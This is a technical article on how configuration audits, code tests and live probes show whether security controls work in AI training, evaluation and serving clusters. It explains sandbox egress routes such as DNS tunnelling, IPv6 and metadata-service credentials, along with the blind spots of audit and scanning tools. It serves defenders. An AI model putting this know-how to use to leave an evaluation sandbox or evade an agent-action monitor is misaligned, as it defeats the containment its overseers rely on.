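# Configuration Audits and Tests as Evidence That Security Controls Work in Deployed AI Infrastructure

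## What it means for a security control to work

A security control is a setting, mechanism or procedure meant to reduce a stated security risk. A firewall rule is a control, and so is a requirement that two people approve every change to a production system. The control objective is the outcome the control is meant to achieve, for example that a certain program cannot reach the internet. A control can be switched on and still fail to meet its objective, for instance because a rule applies to the wrong machines or because traffic takes a route that no rule covers. Developers of AI models rely on controls to protect model weights from theft and to confine the code that models write and run. Someone has to check those controls, and someone else has to judge how far to trust a claim such as "the sandbox has no internet access".

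### The machines and what runs on them

A host is a physical or virtual computer that runs software. The kernel is the core of its operating system and manages memory, files, devices and the network. Programs open files and send packets by making requests to the kernel.

A container runs a program on a host with its own separate view of the operating system. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a container starts from an image, a package of the files the program needs, and relies on the host's kernel for everything else. All the containers on a host therefore share one kernel, which makes them light and quick to start. Sharing a kernel also means that a flaw in it, or a loose setting, can let a program out of its container and onto the host, which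 security engineers call an escape.

Large operators start containers with an orchestrator instead of by hand. This software fetches images from a store called a registry, chooses a host for each container, and may start a replacement elsewhere when a host fails. Kubernetes is a widely used orchestrator, and its official introduction is *Concepts*. In Kubernetes, a host in the cluster is called a node, and the smallest thing an operator can deploy is a pod, which holds one or more containers.

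Hardening a machine means closing off ways to attack it by removing unneeded software and accounts, tightening file permissions, applying patches and limiting what a program may request from the kernel. Chandramouli and colleagues list six levels at which an operator can apply such measures: the image, the registry, the orchestrator, the container, the host operating system and the hardware. They consider it a security benefit that an organisation can build, test and deploy exactly the same software in the same configuration. However, this benefit covers only the image. Network rules are set in the orchestrator, the host or the surrounding network, all of which can differ between two clusters running identical images.

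AI developers use this machinery mainly for training clusters, evaluation sandboxes and model-serving machines. Training clusters are large groups of hosts with specialised processors, and they hold the model's weights and training data during a run. Training jobs often need direct access to those processors and to fast network cards, which limits how strictly an operator can isolate the jobs' containers. Evaluation sandboxes are containers or virtual machines in which a model under test carries out tasks, often by writing and running code, so they routinely run untrusted code. Model-serving machines answer requests from users. They hold a copy of the weights and must accept outside traffic, so their most important controls limit what can leave the machine and keep customers' data separate.

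### Three claims about one control

Saying that a control works can mean at least three things. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) distinguishes them in its assessment step, where the assessor must determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

Suppose the owners of a cluster want to prevent evaluation containers from reaching the internet, so they write a Kubernetes network policy, which lists the traffic that a set of pods may send and receive. The policy is implemented correctly if it exists in the cluster, selects the evaluation pods and permits them no traffic to outside addresses. It operates as intended if the network drops packets that those pods send to outside addresses. It produces the desired outcome if code in the containers has no way to exchange data with the internet.

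A security control can be implemented correctly and still not operate. Kubernetes stores network policies, but a separate network plugin enforces them. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a policy has no effect in a cluster that lacks a controller to implement it. An auditor who lists the policies in such a cluster will find a correctly written policy that blocks no traffic.

A control can also operate as designed without achieving its intended outcome. For example, a network can drop every packet a container addresses to the outside but still let the container send name lookups to an internal server that forwards them to the internet. The network enforces the policy as written, but the people who wrote it did not account for this route.

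Seeing the intended outcome also doesn't prove that the control works. When a connection attempt fails, the policy may have stopped it, but so may a firewall further out or a broken route. The connection is blocked for now, but the block may depend on something that nobody recorded as a control and that an engineer could remove next week without considering the effect on security.

### Design and operating effectiveness

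Auditors who examine companies' internal controls make a slightly different distinction, between suitable design, meaning that a control would meet its objective if it ran as described, and operating effectiveness, meaning that it did run that way. A rule that blocks only IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, is badly designed for a network that also carries IPv6, even if every machine applies it correctly. The network policy with no controller is suitably designed but lacks operating effectiveness, because nothing enforces it.

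Most people in technology meet the distinction between a control's design and its operating effectiveness through SOC 2 reports. In these reports, an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report gives the accountant's opinion on the design of the controls as of a specific date, and a Type II report adds an opinion on their operating effectiveness, according to *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* by the accounting firm Kahn Litwin. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, by the firm Wolf & Company, gives 6 to 18 months as the period a Type II report covers.

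This adds a time period, which NIST's three phrases don't specify. If a control blocks a test connection one afternoon, that is evidence that the control operated that afternoon. The test exercises the control, which a Type I opinion on design doesn't have to do, but like a Type I opinion, it doesn't cover a period.

Anyone relying on a supplier's SOC 2 report should also check what the opinion covers. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the accountant evaluates the supplier's own description of its system and the related controls, and the report includes the tests and their results when operating effectiveness is in scope. If the description contains no control on outgoing traffic from evaluation containers, a clean Type II opinion provides no evidence about that traffic.

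### Examine, interview and test

NIST's manual for assessors is Special Publication 800-53A, the companion to its catalogue of controls. The draft of the current revision, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), came with an announcement that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork to get through an audit. NIST (2022) published the final text as Revision 5, and NIST (2025) updated it to Release 5.2.0. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts its procedures for organisations outside US federal agencies that handle sensitive government information. A Canadian adaptation of that version, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* (2026), took effect in April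 2026.

The manual gives the assessor three methods. To examine is to review, inspect, study or analyse something, such as a policy document, a network design or a machine's settings. To interview is to talk with the people involved. To test is to exercise a mechanism or an activity under specified conditions and compare what it does with what it should do. For the evaluation containers, an assessor might examine the network policy stored in the cluster, ask the platform engineers who can grant exceptions and when they last did, and start a container that attempts a connection. Interviews are useful because an engineer may well mention a temporary exception that isn't in any document the assessor thought to request.

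NIST uses "test" to cover more than attempted connections, which causes confusion. The *Risk Management Framework* counts automated checks that compare a desired state with an actual state, such as configuration scans, as tests. The previous edition of the manual, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), lists the testing of configuration settings alongside penetration testing, in which skilled people try to break in. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s *Intent & Behavior Evaluation* instead groups configuration scans with interviews as ways to evaluate intent, and says that evaluating behaviour requires someone to observe or simulate real activity.

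OpenSSF's boundary is more useful for determining whether code can get out of a sandbox. In the cluster with no controller, a scanner that reads the network policy will report a pass, and under NIST's vocabulary the assessor can truthfully record that pass as a test result. The scan is better called a configuration audit, which compares a system's settings with a list of required settings but does not exercise the control. When an assessor reports only having "tested" a control, the reader needs to know the procedure before giving the word any weight.

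Each method has two attributes, depth and coverage, and each attribute can be basic, focused or comprehensive. Depth is the rigour and level of detail of the work. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for older revisions, explains that even at the basic level of examination, observing a mechanism means looking at it directly rather than reading someone else's description. For example, an assessor observes the policy by querying the cluster, not by reading an engineer's summary. For tests, depth in the 2014 edition depends on how much the tester knows about the internals. Basic, or black-box, testing assumes no knowledge, focused testing assumes some, and comprehensive testing assumes substantial knowledge, down to source code. A tester with no knowledge of the network will try the obvious outside address, but one who has the network design can see that the name server forwards queries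 and will try that as well.

Coverage describes which types of thing the assessor examines and how many of each. NIST describes basic coverage as a representative sample, focused coverage as that sample plus specific items of particular importance, and comprehensive coverage as a sufficiently large sample plus such items. Suppose that one node in a 400-node cluster lacks the rule that blocks outgoing traffic. A random sample of 20 nodes has a 5% chance of including it. If 20 nodes lack the rule, a random sample of 20 still misses all of them about 35% of the time. An assessor who also checks the newest nodes and those with recorded exceptions may do far better than one who only enlarges the sample.

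More depth and coverage are not enough to establish the third of NIST's claims, that a control produces the desired outcome. In the 2014 wording, basic work is enough to determine whether controls are in place and "free of obvious errors". Comprehensive work gives further grounds for confidence that they are implemented correctly and operate as intended "on an ongoing and consistent basis", with support for improving their effectiveness. Neither description mentions the desired outcome. To assess it, an assessor must state the outcome in terms that an observation could contradict, and choose methods that could produce such an observation.

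### Two meanings of "code testing"

A further ambiguity comes from software engineering. NIST's glossary entry for *black box testing* gives one definition for software, where the method applies at every level from a single unit of code to final acceptance, and another for the assessment of controls. Engineers also use "code testing" in both senses.

Code testing can mean running automated tests that are stored in a repository with the code, usually before deployment. Such a test might generate the network policy from its template and check that the policy permits no outgoing traffic. It can pass on a laptop without access to a cluster. Code testing can also mean running a script against the live system. The script starts a container on the production cluster, tries to connect to an outside server and reports the result. Both kinds of test may appear as a green tick on the same dashboard,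 but the repository test is evidence of what the software would set up, while the script is evidence of what the deployed system did.

The first can be called a code test and the second a live probe. A live probe is a harmless attempt, on the deployed system, to do something the control should block or report. An adversarial test is an open-ended attempt to defeat the control, and penetration testing is the usual example. NIST notes that tests typically check a mechanism against predefined specifications, whereas penetration testing can reveal characteristics that are not in any specification. Someone has to write down a live probe's expected result beforehand, so the probe can be no better than the claim it checks.

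### Writing a control as a checkable claim

Assessors who follow NIST's approach break a requirement into small statements, each beginning "Determine if". Ross and Pillitteri, for example, split a rule on administrators' accounts into three statements: that the organisation has defined which people or roles may hold such accounts, that only they hold them, and that the holders must use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The assessor judges each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The same method suits claims about AI infrastructure, which are usually worded more loosely than these statements.

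"Evaluation containers cannot reach the internet" is a fair summary of an intention. To check it, an assessor needs to know which workload it concerns, which action the control should prevent, against whom, on which machines and at what time. A version with those parts filled in might run as follows:

> From 1 to 31 March, code that a model runs in any container the evaluation service starts on any node of cluster A, with whatever rights the container gives that code, cannot exchange data with a machine outside the company's network.

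Each part of the longer claim specifies something the short version left open. The workload is every container that the evaluation service starts, including helper containers but not one that an engineer starts by hand to debug a problem. The action is exchanging data by any means, which is much broader than opening a connection. If the concern is theft, even this may be too narrow, because data can be stolen without any reply coming back. The opponent is code inside the container. The claim would probably be false against an employee with administrator rights over the cluster, who could delete the policy, so the developer would need a separate claim and separate controls for that case. "Any node" includes nodes that joined recently. The dates matter because deployed systems drift, meaning that later changes move them away from the state that someone checked.

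The claim is still too large for a single probe. It divides according to the routes that data could take:

| Route | Sub-claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connections | No packet from the container reaches an outside IPv4 address, under any protocol | The testers' own outside server logs a packet from the container |
| Name lookup | No lookup in the container causes a query to an outside name server | The name server for a domain the testers own logs a query for a name they have just invented |
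| IPv6 | No packet from the container reaches an outside IPv6 address | The testers' outside server logs a packet over IPv6 |
| Shared internal services | No service within the container's reach passes data to or from the outside on its behalf | A proxy or package store fetches a file from the testers' server at the container's request |
| Cloud metadata address | The container gets no response from the metadata service | The service returns anything, above all a credential |

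Name lookup has its own line because it can carry data even when every direct connection fails. To turn a name into an address, the container sends the name to an internal server, which may forward the query until it reaches the domain's operator. A program can put stolen data into the name, a few dozen characters at a time, and read instructions out of the answer. IPv6 is listed because firewalls often hold their IPv4 and IPv6 rules separately, and an engineer can write one set and forget the other.

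Shared internal services are harder, because evaluations often need some of them. A model that has to install software during a task may need a package store, and the store needs the internet. An accurate claim includes this exception ("except for downloads from the approved list"), and supporting it requires checking that the store will fetch nothing else. The host can also act as a shared service. Kubernetes always allows traffic between a pod and the node it runs on, so a network policy based on addresses will not stop a container from reaching a proxy on its own node.

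Cloud providers run a metadata service at a fixed local address, 169.254.169.254 on the largest clouds, from which a machine can learn its own details and often obtain temporary credentials. With the right credential, code in the container might copy files to storage that outsiders can read, or change the network rules. The metadata address is included for this reason, although someone who read the original sentence literally would leave it out because requests to it never touch the public internet. If the service responds, the tester also needs to check what any credential it provides permits.

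The whole claim can still be true when one of its five sub-claims is refuted, because some of them are stricter than the claim itself. For example, a packet that gets out but brings no reply is not yet an exchange of data, and the metadata service may answer without giving the container a credential that opens a way out. After either result, the testers must still find out how far the route goes before anyone repeats the claim. Support for all five sub-claims supports the whole only to the extent that the list is complete, and it may not be. It could omit a program that escapes to the host, where the pod's network rules no longer apply, or a shared disk that another machine slowly copies elsewhere. An untried route is not evidence that the control works. Ross and Pillitteri define "other than satisfied" to include cases in which the assessor could not obtain enough information to decide.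 If nobody has sent a packet over IPv6 or established that the network does not carry it, the finding for the IPv6 sub-claim is "other than satisfied", and the claim about evaluation containers remains open.

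## How to run a configuration audit and read its result

An auditor of the evaluation cluster starts from a published list of settings, runs a tool that compares the cluster with the list, and then works out which results bear on the claim that code in the containers cannot exchange data with the outside. The last step is the hard one, because the tool may return a hundred results of which only a few concern outgoing traffic.

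### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is a published list of recommended or required settings for a product. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, produces its Benchmarks through a community consensus process. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes Security Technical Implementation Guides, or STIGs, for the US Department of Defense. CIS (2026) announced the current Kubernetes Benchmark, and CIS's *Docker* page lists the current one for Docker, a widely used program for building and running containers. DISA's *Kubernetes Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) is the military counterpart. The software that automates these lists tends to lag behind them:

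| Baseline | Current release | Written for | Release that the usual tool automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS Kubernetes Benchmark | 2.0.1 | Kubernetes 1.34 and 1.35 | 1.12 (kube-bench 0.15.6) |
| CIS Docker Benchmark | 1.8.0 | Docker Server 28 | 1.6.0 (Docker Bench for Security) |
| DISA Kubernetes STIG | Version 2, Release 6, 1 April 2026 (92 rules) | Kubernetes 1.16.7 and newer | Version 2, Release 4 (DISA's own automated checks) |

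Aqua Security makes the free tool kube-bench. When GoLinuxCloud's tutorial *Audit Kubernetes Against the CIS Benchmark with kube-bench* ran it on Kubernetes 1.36, the tool had no matching list and fell back to version 1.12, which supports Kubernetes 1.32 to 1.34. Docker publishes Docker Bench for Security, a script whose documentation names version 1.6.0. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the script's last change as October 2024.

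Lagging a release behind is sometimes harmless, as with DISA's Release 6, which makes no substantive change to Release 5 from January 2026. Other lags matter a good deal. Version 2.0.0 of the CIS Benchmark for Ubuntu Linux 24.04 added 122 recommendations and dropped 101, so a host's score on it isn't comparable with a score on the previous version. DISA revises its guides often, so an auditor should look for a newer release before starting.

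The choice of list also determines which controls the audit covers. Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues compared eight hardening guidelines in *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) and found large differences in the issues they cover. According to NIST's *Kubernetes STIG Ver 2, Rel 6 Checklist Details* (2021), the features of the network plugin are outside the scope of DISA's guide, so the evaluation cluster could satisfy all 92 rules without enforcing its network policies. The CIS list includes a check that the plugin supports network policies, but a person has to carry it out.

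A supplier's label may cover less than it seems to. Docker sells hardened images that it marks as CIS-compliant, but according to its documentation, they address only the Benchmark's section on images. The customer is still responsible for the host, the Docker service and the way an operator starts the container.

### What one check does

Aqua Security's *Test and config files* documents how kube-bench stores a recommendation. One recommendation is that the API server, which receives every request to the cluster, should refuse anonymous requests. Its entry holds a number, a title, a command to run and a test to apply to the command's output. The command lists the machine's running processes and keeps the API server's line. The tool looks in that line for the option `--anonymous-auth` and compares its value with `false`. If they match, the check passes, without the tool ever sending the API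 server an anonymous request. Other entries test whether a number exceeds a limit, whether file permissions are strict enough, or only whether an option is present.

Aqua Security's *Flags and commands* defines the four results the tool can return for a check. PASS means the check ran and found the expected value. FAIL usually means it ran and found something else, but a check that counts towards the score also returns FAIL if the tool could not run it. WARN means a person has to investigate. INFO needs no action, and the tool also returns it for any check it was told to skip.

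Manual checks cause the most confusion. According to Aqua's documentation, they always return WARN because a person must do them. In GoLinuxCloud's run, however, several checks that CIS labels manual returned PASS because the tool's files include a command for them. One was "Minimize access to secrets", but no command can determine how much access is the minimum. Before relying on a PASS for a manual check, the auditor should read the command that produced it. Engineers who run kube-bench automatically before each release can use its exit code to detect failures, but WARN does not count as a failure, so a release can go ahead even if nobody has done the manual checks.

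### Running the tool

The auditor has to run kube-bench on every kind of machine and select the matching group of checks each time. GoLinuxCloud ran it on a cluster with one control-plane node, which runs the software that manages the cluster, and one worker node, which runs the containers. Excluding the checks on cluster-wide policies, the runs returned 98 results: 63 PASS, 14 FAIL and 21 WARN. Someone who ran only the group named "master" would have missed the five checks on user authentication and audit logging, all of which returned WARN.

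Customers of a managed service often cannot inspect the control plane. Kubermatic's *Benchmark on Kubernetes 1.35.2 with KKP 2.30.5* (2026), a Kubernetes platform company's audit of its own product, covers only the worker nodes and policies. An AI developer that rents its clusters will have the same gap in its audit and needs the provider's evidence to fill it.

Other tools work on other layers:

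- Docker Bench for Security checks a Docker host and the containers on it. When it runs as a container itself, it shares the host's network and process list and can read much of its file system, so on a machine that holds model weights the auditor should fix and review the exact version first.
- Trivy checks images and Kubernetes objects. Trivy's *Configuration Auditing* describes a version that stays in the cluster and continuously compares its workloads and network policies with built-in rules.
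- OpenSCAP compares a Linux host with a machine-readable list that the auditor chooses.
- Lynis also audits Linux hosts, and condenses its findings into a single hardening score.

Scores from different tools are not interchangeable. *A Unified Compliance Aggregator Framework for Automated Multi-Tool Security Assessment* (2026) followed Linux systems through successive rounds of hardening. At the start, Lynis scored them 59, while OpenSCAP found that they met 67.4% of a 43-rule list and 57.8% of a CIS list. At the end, Lynis scored them 66, and OpenSCAP found that they met 34 of the 43 rules (the paper prints 77.3%, but 34 of 43 is 79.1%) and 67.1% of the CIS list. The CIS result went from 137 of 237 rules to 163 of 243, so the denominator changed between runs even with the same tool and list. An auditor should report which rules changed and put the percentage in a footnote, if anywhere.

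### Four places to read a setting

A check is only as good as the place it reads from. The network policy on the evaluation containers exists in four forms, and each can be correct while the next is wrong:

| Place | What the auditor finds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file | The policy file in the repository permits no outgoing traffic | Nobody applied the file, or an engineer later edited the policy in the cluster |
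| The object stored by the orchestrator | The cluster holds the policy, and it selects the evaluation pods | The network plugin ignores policies, or runs with enforcement switched off |
| The running process's launch parameters | The plugin on each node started with enforcement on | It failed to load its rules, or another program removed them |
| The kernel's own report | The node's kernel lists rules that drop the pods' outgoing packets | Traffic takes a route that no rule covers |

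The effective setting, meaning the value the running system applies, is towards the bottom of the table, and most audit checks read nearer the top. DISA's Kubernetes guide has the auditor search the control plane's files for some settings, list the objects in a default area of the cluster for another, and read the process list for several more. Files are easy to read but can mislead, because a process may load its file only when it starts. This is why DISA's instructions for correcting the kubelet, the agent that starts containers on each node, end with a restart. If an engineer edits the file and forgets the restart, the file passes the audit but the kubelet keeps using the old value. An auditor can catch this by comparing the time of the last edit with the time the process started.

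The same setting can also have different values in two places. An operator can set the kubelet's anonymous access in its configuration file or on its command line, and the command line takes precedence. DISA therefore requires the auditor to check both places. The auditor records a finding if the option appears on the command line at all, and the file must disable anonymous access. According to Aqua's documentation, a command-line option, a file entry or an environment variable can each satisfy the check in kube-bench, so a PASS alone doesn't show which of them held the value.

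An audit tool may read the same setting from different places on different hosts. To check a Linux audit rule, which tells the kernel what events to log, Docker Bench uses `auditctl` to list the rules currently loaded in the kernel. If `auditctl` is missing, Docker Bench looks for the rule in a file instead. Two hosts can therefore pass the same check, one because the rule is loaded in the kernel and the other because the rule appears in a file.

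The effect of a setting can also change when the setting itself does not. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (Zhang, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-hour outage at Reddit in March 2023. A network setting selected machines by a label that a new version of Kubernetes had made obsolete, so traffic went to a destination that did not exist. Comparing the stored object with the file would have shown no difference. If a network policy selects the evaluation pods by an outdated label, it will select nothing, and the pods' traffic will be as unrestricted as if that policy did not exist.

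### Exceptions and the record

No working cluster passes every check, so the auditor needs a written reason for each failure. GoLinuxCloud suggests recording the check number, the reason, the risk, any compensating control, the owner, a review date and the evidence. It also suggests that the operator skip the check. Leaving it on seems better, because the FAIL then stays in the output beside its explanation.

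Kubermatic keeps its exceptions in a file and matches each new result against it. Its July 2026 audit has 59 results: 18 passes, 26 warnings, 12 passes with conditions, 3 expected failures and no other failures. The three expected failures are false positives. Kubermatic stores the kubelet's settings in a file that is not among the paths kube-bench searches, so the tool tried a different file, which did not exist, and returned FAIL. The company states that the real file has the correct values. A reviewer can confirm this by opening the file named on the kubelet's command line.

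The exceptions need checking too. At least two of the reasons Kubermatic gives are about a different check from the one being excused. For example, its reason for allowing containers to use the host's network ports is about containers that mount the host's directories. The most likely cause is that CIS renumbered its checks and the file kept the old numbers. The 26 warnings also need review, even though the summary shows zero failures. They include the two checks that matter most for the evaluation cluster, both of which Kubermatic leaves to the operator: whether the plugin supports network policies and whether every part of the cluster has one.

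A result is of little use later unless someone can reproduce it. The auditor should keep the complete output in machine-readable form, with the date, the exact command, the versions of the tool, the list of checks and the cluster, and the exceptions in force. The version of the list needs particular care because kube-bench may assume an old release of Kubernetes and choose the wrong checks when it has no access to the cluster's API. For the few checks that bear on the claim, the auditor should also record the value found. Kube-bench's option for printing results shows this value only for failures.

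The record should also list the machines. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares infrastructure files written by language models and by people. The researchers ran three scanners on 1,196 generated files and kept a manifest to prove that every scanner had covered every file, because scanner output "degrades silently when a file cannot be parsed". Nodes can drop out of an audit in the same way. A total for 400 nodes doesn't show whether a node had no problems or returned no results.

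### How far scanners agree, and how often they err

Most studies of these tools test scanners on files, before anything runs. Krieger and colleagues built 241 Kubernetes files, each with a single deliberate fault, to cover 79 recommendations, and ran ten scanners on them. The scanners differed substantially in which faults they covered and how severely they rated them. Some of this difference is expected, because the tools' rule sets range from about 20 rules to more than 260. The study excluded tools that need a running cluster, such as kube-bench.

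Zhang and colleagues collected 719 real defects from 2,260 configuration files in 185 open-source repositories and sorted them into 15 categories. Eight scanners together could detect 8 of the 15 categories. The researchers then wrote a checker for two of the categories that every scanner missed, and it found 26 previously unknown defects that the projects' developers confirmed. Many of the 719 defects caused crashes and outages, so the result is better evidence about configuration mistakes in general than about security settings.

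*Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts* (2024), a smaller study, looked at why tools disagree. It ran seven tools on 60 popular Helm charts, which are packages of Kubernetes configuration. Most of the tools raised false alarms. Some configurations satisfied a tool but had no effect in practice; the study's example is the requirement, in two of the tools, that some network policy cover each workload. Some tools accepted a policy with rules for incoming traffic alone, while others required rules for both directions. On the evaluation cluster, a tool that accepts incoming rules alone would pass a policy that leaves all outgoing traffic open.

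Even a publisher's own scanner can check for something other than what its list requires. *Hardening with Scapolite* (2022) describes how testers at the engineering company Siemens compared CIS's scanner with their own scripts for Windows 10. One written rule required them to disable a setting, but the scanner passed only machines where nobody had configured it. Testers kept rediscovering such false alarms until they began to document them.

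A plain rate of missed faults is available only from a neighbouring field. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) tested the scanning services that certify online shops by hiring them to scan a purpose-built website. The best approved scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws that were detectable from outside, or 72%. The site's logs showed that scanners had tried the relevant attacks but failed to detect the flaws. These services probe a website and do not read settings, so the figure should not be applied to kube-bench or OpenSCAP. None of these studies measured how often a PASS on a live cluster is wrong, so an auditor who needs to trust a particular PASS can check it by hand in a few minutes or run a second tool that reads from a different place.

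### What audits do well

Audits are useful mainly because they can cover many settings and machines. A CIS list for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, which CIS (2025) derived from a DISA guide, has 452 rules, and no team will write live probes for all of them. Audits also mostly read settings and rarely change anything, so operators can run them on production machines. Once the tool is in place, each additional node takes little extra work to check. The auditor can therefore check every node instead of a sample, though the check must still read the right place on each.

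An audit is also easy to repeat. GoLinuxCloud's auditor found a kubelet file that every user on the machine could read, tightened its permissions, and reran that one check, which passed. The same command can run every night to detect when a setting drifts.

An audit gives its strongest evidence when it finds that a required control is missing. If the cluster has no network policy that selects the evaluation pods, then no network policy restricts them, regardless of what the network plugin supports. Something else may still block the traffic, but the developer can no longer credit the policy. Finding the policy is much weaker evidence that it works, for the reasons in the table of four places. An auditor with only an hour should therefore look for missing controls first.

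One published rating of the protection that a configuration audit provides is low. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre founded by the non-profit MITRE, rates security products against MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. Its *Azure docker_host_hardening Mappings* covers a Microsoft service that continuously compares Docker containers with the CIS Docker Benchmark and raises an alert when they differ. The Center lists nine techniques, eight under protection and one under detection, and rates the service "minimal" for every one. These ratings are expert judgements of the service itself, and a host may be considerably better protected if its owner acts on the alerts. Because an alert doesn't stop an attack by itself, a developer that reports continuous benchmark assessment as a safeguard should also report how quickly it fixes what the assessment finds.

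Some baselines try to check whether controls work as well as how they are configured. Check V-233243 in DISA's *Container Platform Security Requirements Guide* (2025) requires a container platform to verify that its own security functions work correctly, at startup, on an administrator's command or every 30 days. The guide's reason is that a function may otherwise fail without anyone noticing. But the assessor only reviews the platform's documentation and confirms that the self-tests are configured. The assessor does not have to run a self-test or read the latest result, so a platform could pass even if its self-tests had failed every night for a month. Because the guide covers container platforms of every make, it can hardly prescribe an exact command, but an assessor can ask for the log of the latest self-test and then break one security function on a spare machine to see whether the next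 self-test reports it.

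## What testing the code shows about the deployed control

Code tests usually run in a build system, where an engineer can break a control on purpose without exposing a real model or its weights. But the build system lacks most of the production system, so the test uses stand-ins for the missing parts, such as a fake cluster that only records the requests a program sends it. A passing test is therefore evidence only about the real parts that ran.

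### Unit and integration tests

On the evaluation cluster, a program called the launcher uses Kubernetes to start a container for each task. A unit test, which runs one small piece of code by itself, can give the launcher a sample task, replace Kubernetes with a fake, and inspect the launcher's request. It might check that the pod has the label the network policy uses to select evaluation pods, and that the request doesn't include access to the host's network. A pass shows that the launcher requests these restrictions for that task. No container starts, so the test can't show whether a cluster applies them. The test should read the label from the policy file, because a test with its own copy would still pass if someone renamed the label in the policy.

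Checking the whole request as well as the outcome can catch faults that checking the outcome alone would miss. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a system Shaw built to check an AI agent's actions against a policy before they run. Shaw changed the code that passes on each action so that it dropped the action's arguments. In 97 of 217 cases the policy decision stayed the same, and only a comparison with the recorded request revealed the fault.

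An integration test runs several real parts together. Here it would start a container in the build system with the launcher's settings, and code inside the container would try to reach an outside server. The container software and kernel are real, but they belong to the build machine. The test cluster is small and temporary, often uses a different network plugin from the production cluster, and may have no cloud metadata service. The test can also pass just because the build machines have no internet access, so it also needs to show that a second, unrestricted container can reach the server.

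Adding tests doesn't help if they all use the same stand-ins for the real system. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a study by Bilal and Mughal of a rental-search assistant. The assistant's test suite grew to 1,553 cases in six weeks and passed continuously, while users kept finding defects. Of 252 bug fixes, 110 were for defects that escaped at four boundaries where component tests could not observe the real system.

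### Policies written as code

Kubernetes can require a policy engine's approval before each new pod starts. Open Policy Agent (OPA), which uses rules written in the Rego language and connects to Kubernetes through Gatekeeper, is one such engine. Kyverno is another. Because both engines' rules are code, engineers can test them without a cluster.

In an OPA test, the engine and the rules are real, and the tester supplies the input, such as the description of a pod. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* explains that a test can also replace the data the rules consult and the functions they call. In one example, a fake function that accepts the text "my-jwt" replaces the one that verifies signed tokens. The passing test shows that the rule allows a request once the signature check succeeds, but it does not check a signature.

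Kyverno provides a test program built from the same code as its engine but distributed separately. It reads policies, sample objects and expected results from files. Other files supply canned web service replies and the labels of namespaces, which are named divisions of a cluster. A policy that applies only to namespaces labelled `production` can therefore pass every test and still skip the real production namespace if nobody labelled it. "Pass" in the output means that the result matched the expectation, so an object that breaks the policy appears as "Pass" if the tester expected it to fail.

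Some of these tools can succeed without testing anything. `opa test` succeeds when it finds no tests, unless the engineer adds `--fail-on-empty`. Gatekeeper's *The gator CLI* describes two similar problems. `gator verify` silently ignores a file that isn't declared as a test suite, and `gator test` exits successfully when an object violates a policy that is in dry-run mode. A build pipeline should therefore record how many tests ran and stop if the number falls unexpectedly.

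### A registry allowlist with a missing slash

Suppose the company allows its evaluation cluster to run only images from its own registry. An image from anywhere else could contain an outsider's code, which would run beside the model under test. Gatekeeper's library has a policy for this, `k8sallowedrepos`, which admits an image if its name begins with any entry on a list.

In February 2025, Aqua Security's *OPA Gatekeeper Bypass Reveals Risks in Kubernetes Policy Engines* showed that this matching goes wrong when an entry lacks a closing slash. The entry `myregistry.com` also admits images from `myregistry.com.attacker.com`, a name that anyone who owns `attacker.com` can create. Similarly, the entry `openpolicyagent`, for an account on the public registry Docker Hub, also admits images from `openpolicyagent-attacker`, which an attacker could register. Aqua's researchers found many real configurations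 without the slash.

Three test inputs are enough to show the fault:

| Image in the request | Correct decision | Decision with `myregistry.com` | Decision with `myregistry.com/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `myregistry.com/eval-runner:1.4` | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| `nginx` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `myregistry.com.attacker.com/eval-runner:1.4` | Refuse | **Admit** | Refuse |

An audit that looks for the policy finds it present, set to refuse violations and applied to the right pods. A test suite that contains only the first input also passes, but it would pass even if the policy did not exist. Adding `nginx`, an ordinary public image, shows that the policy refuses at least one image, but a test fails only when the suite includes the look-alike name.

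An audit can find the missing slash if it has a rule for it. After the research, Aqua added one to its scanner, Trivy, and Aqua Security's *Gatekeeper repo reference is ambiguously open-ended* rates the fault as high severity. But Aqua could write the rule only after someone had discovered the fault, and the rule covers Gatekeeper. The look-alike input also works on other engines. Aqua's researchers found a similar fault in a Kyverno template that adds a wildcard to the end of every entry.

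The replacement policy, described in Gatekeeper's *Allowed Images*, requires an exact match unless an entry ends in `*`. If an operator enters `myregistry.com`, the cluster refuses the company's own images, and people notice the mistake quickly. Entering `myregistry.com*` brings the old fault back. A team can start from the samples published with the policy, which include an ordinary foreign image and several look-alikes.

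### Regressions and inputs too risky for production

Once the look-alike is in the suite, it is tested on every change, so if an engineer later drops the slash while tidying the list, the build fails before the change reaches the cluster. Policy tests are also fast. The four in Open Policy Agent's introductory example took less than two microseconds each, so a team can run thousands of cases, including ones that a person would not think to write.

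Shaw generated 1,360 such cases, with very large numbers, odd spellings of addresses and unusual characters. They exposed a fault that the handwritten cases had missed. Oathpost can check a coding agent's actions through a hook, a small program that the agent calls before each action. If an argument contained a whole number of 2⁵³ or more, the hook never requested a policy decision. Under the default setting, it let the action proceed and only increased a counter of missing evidence.

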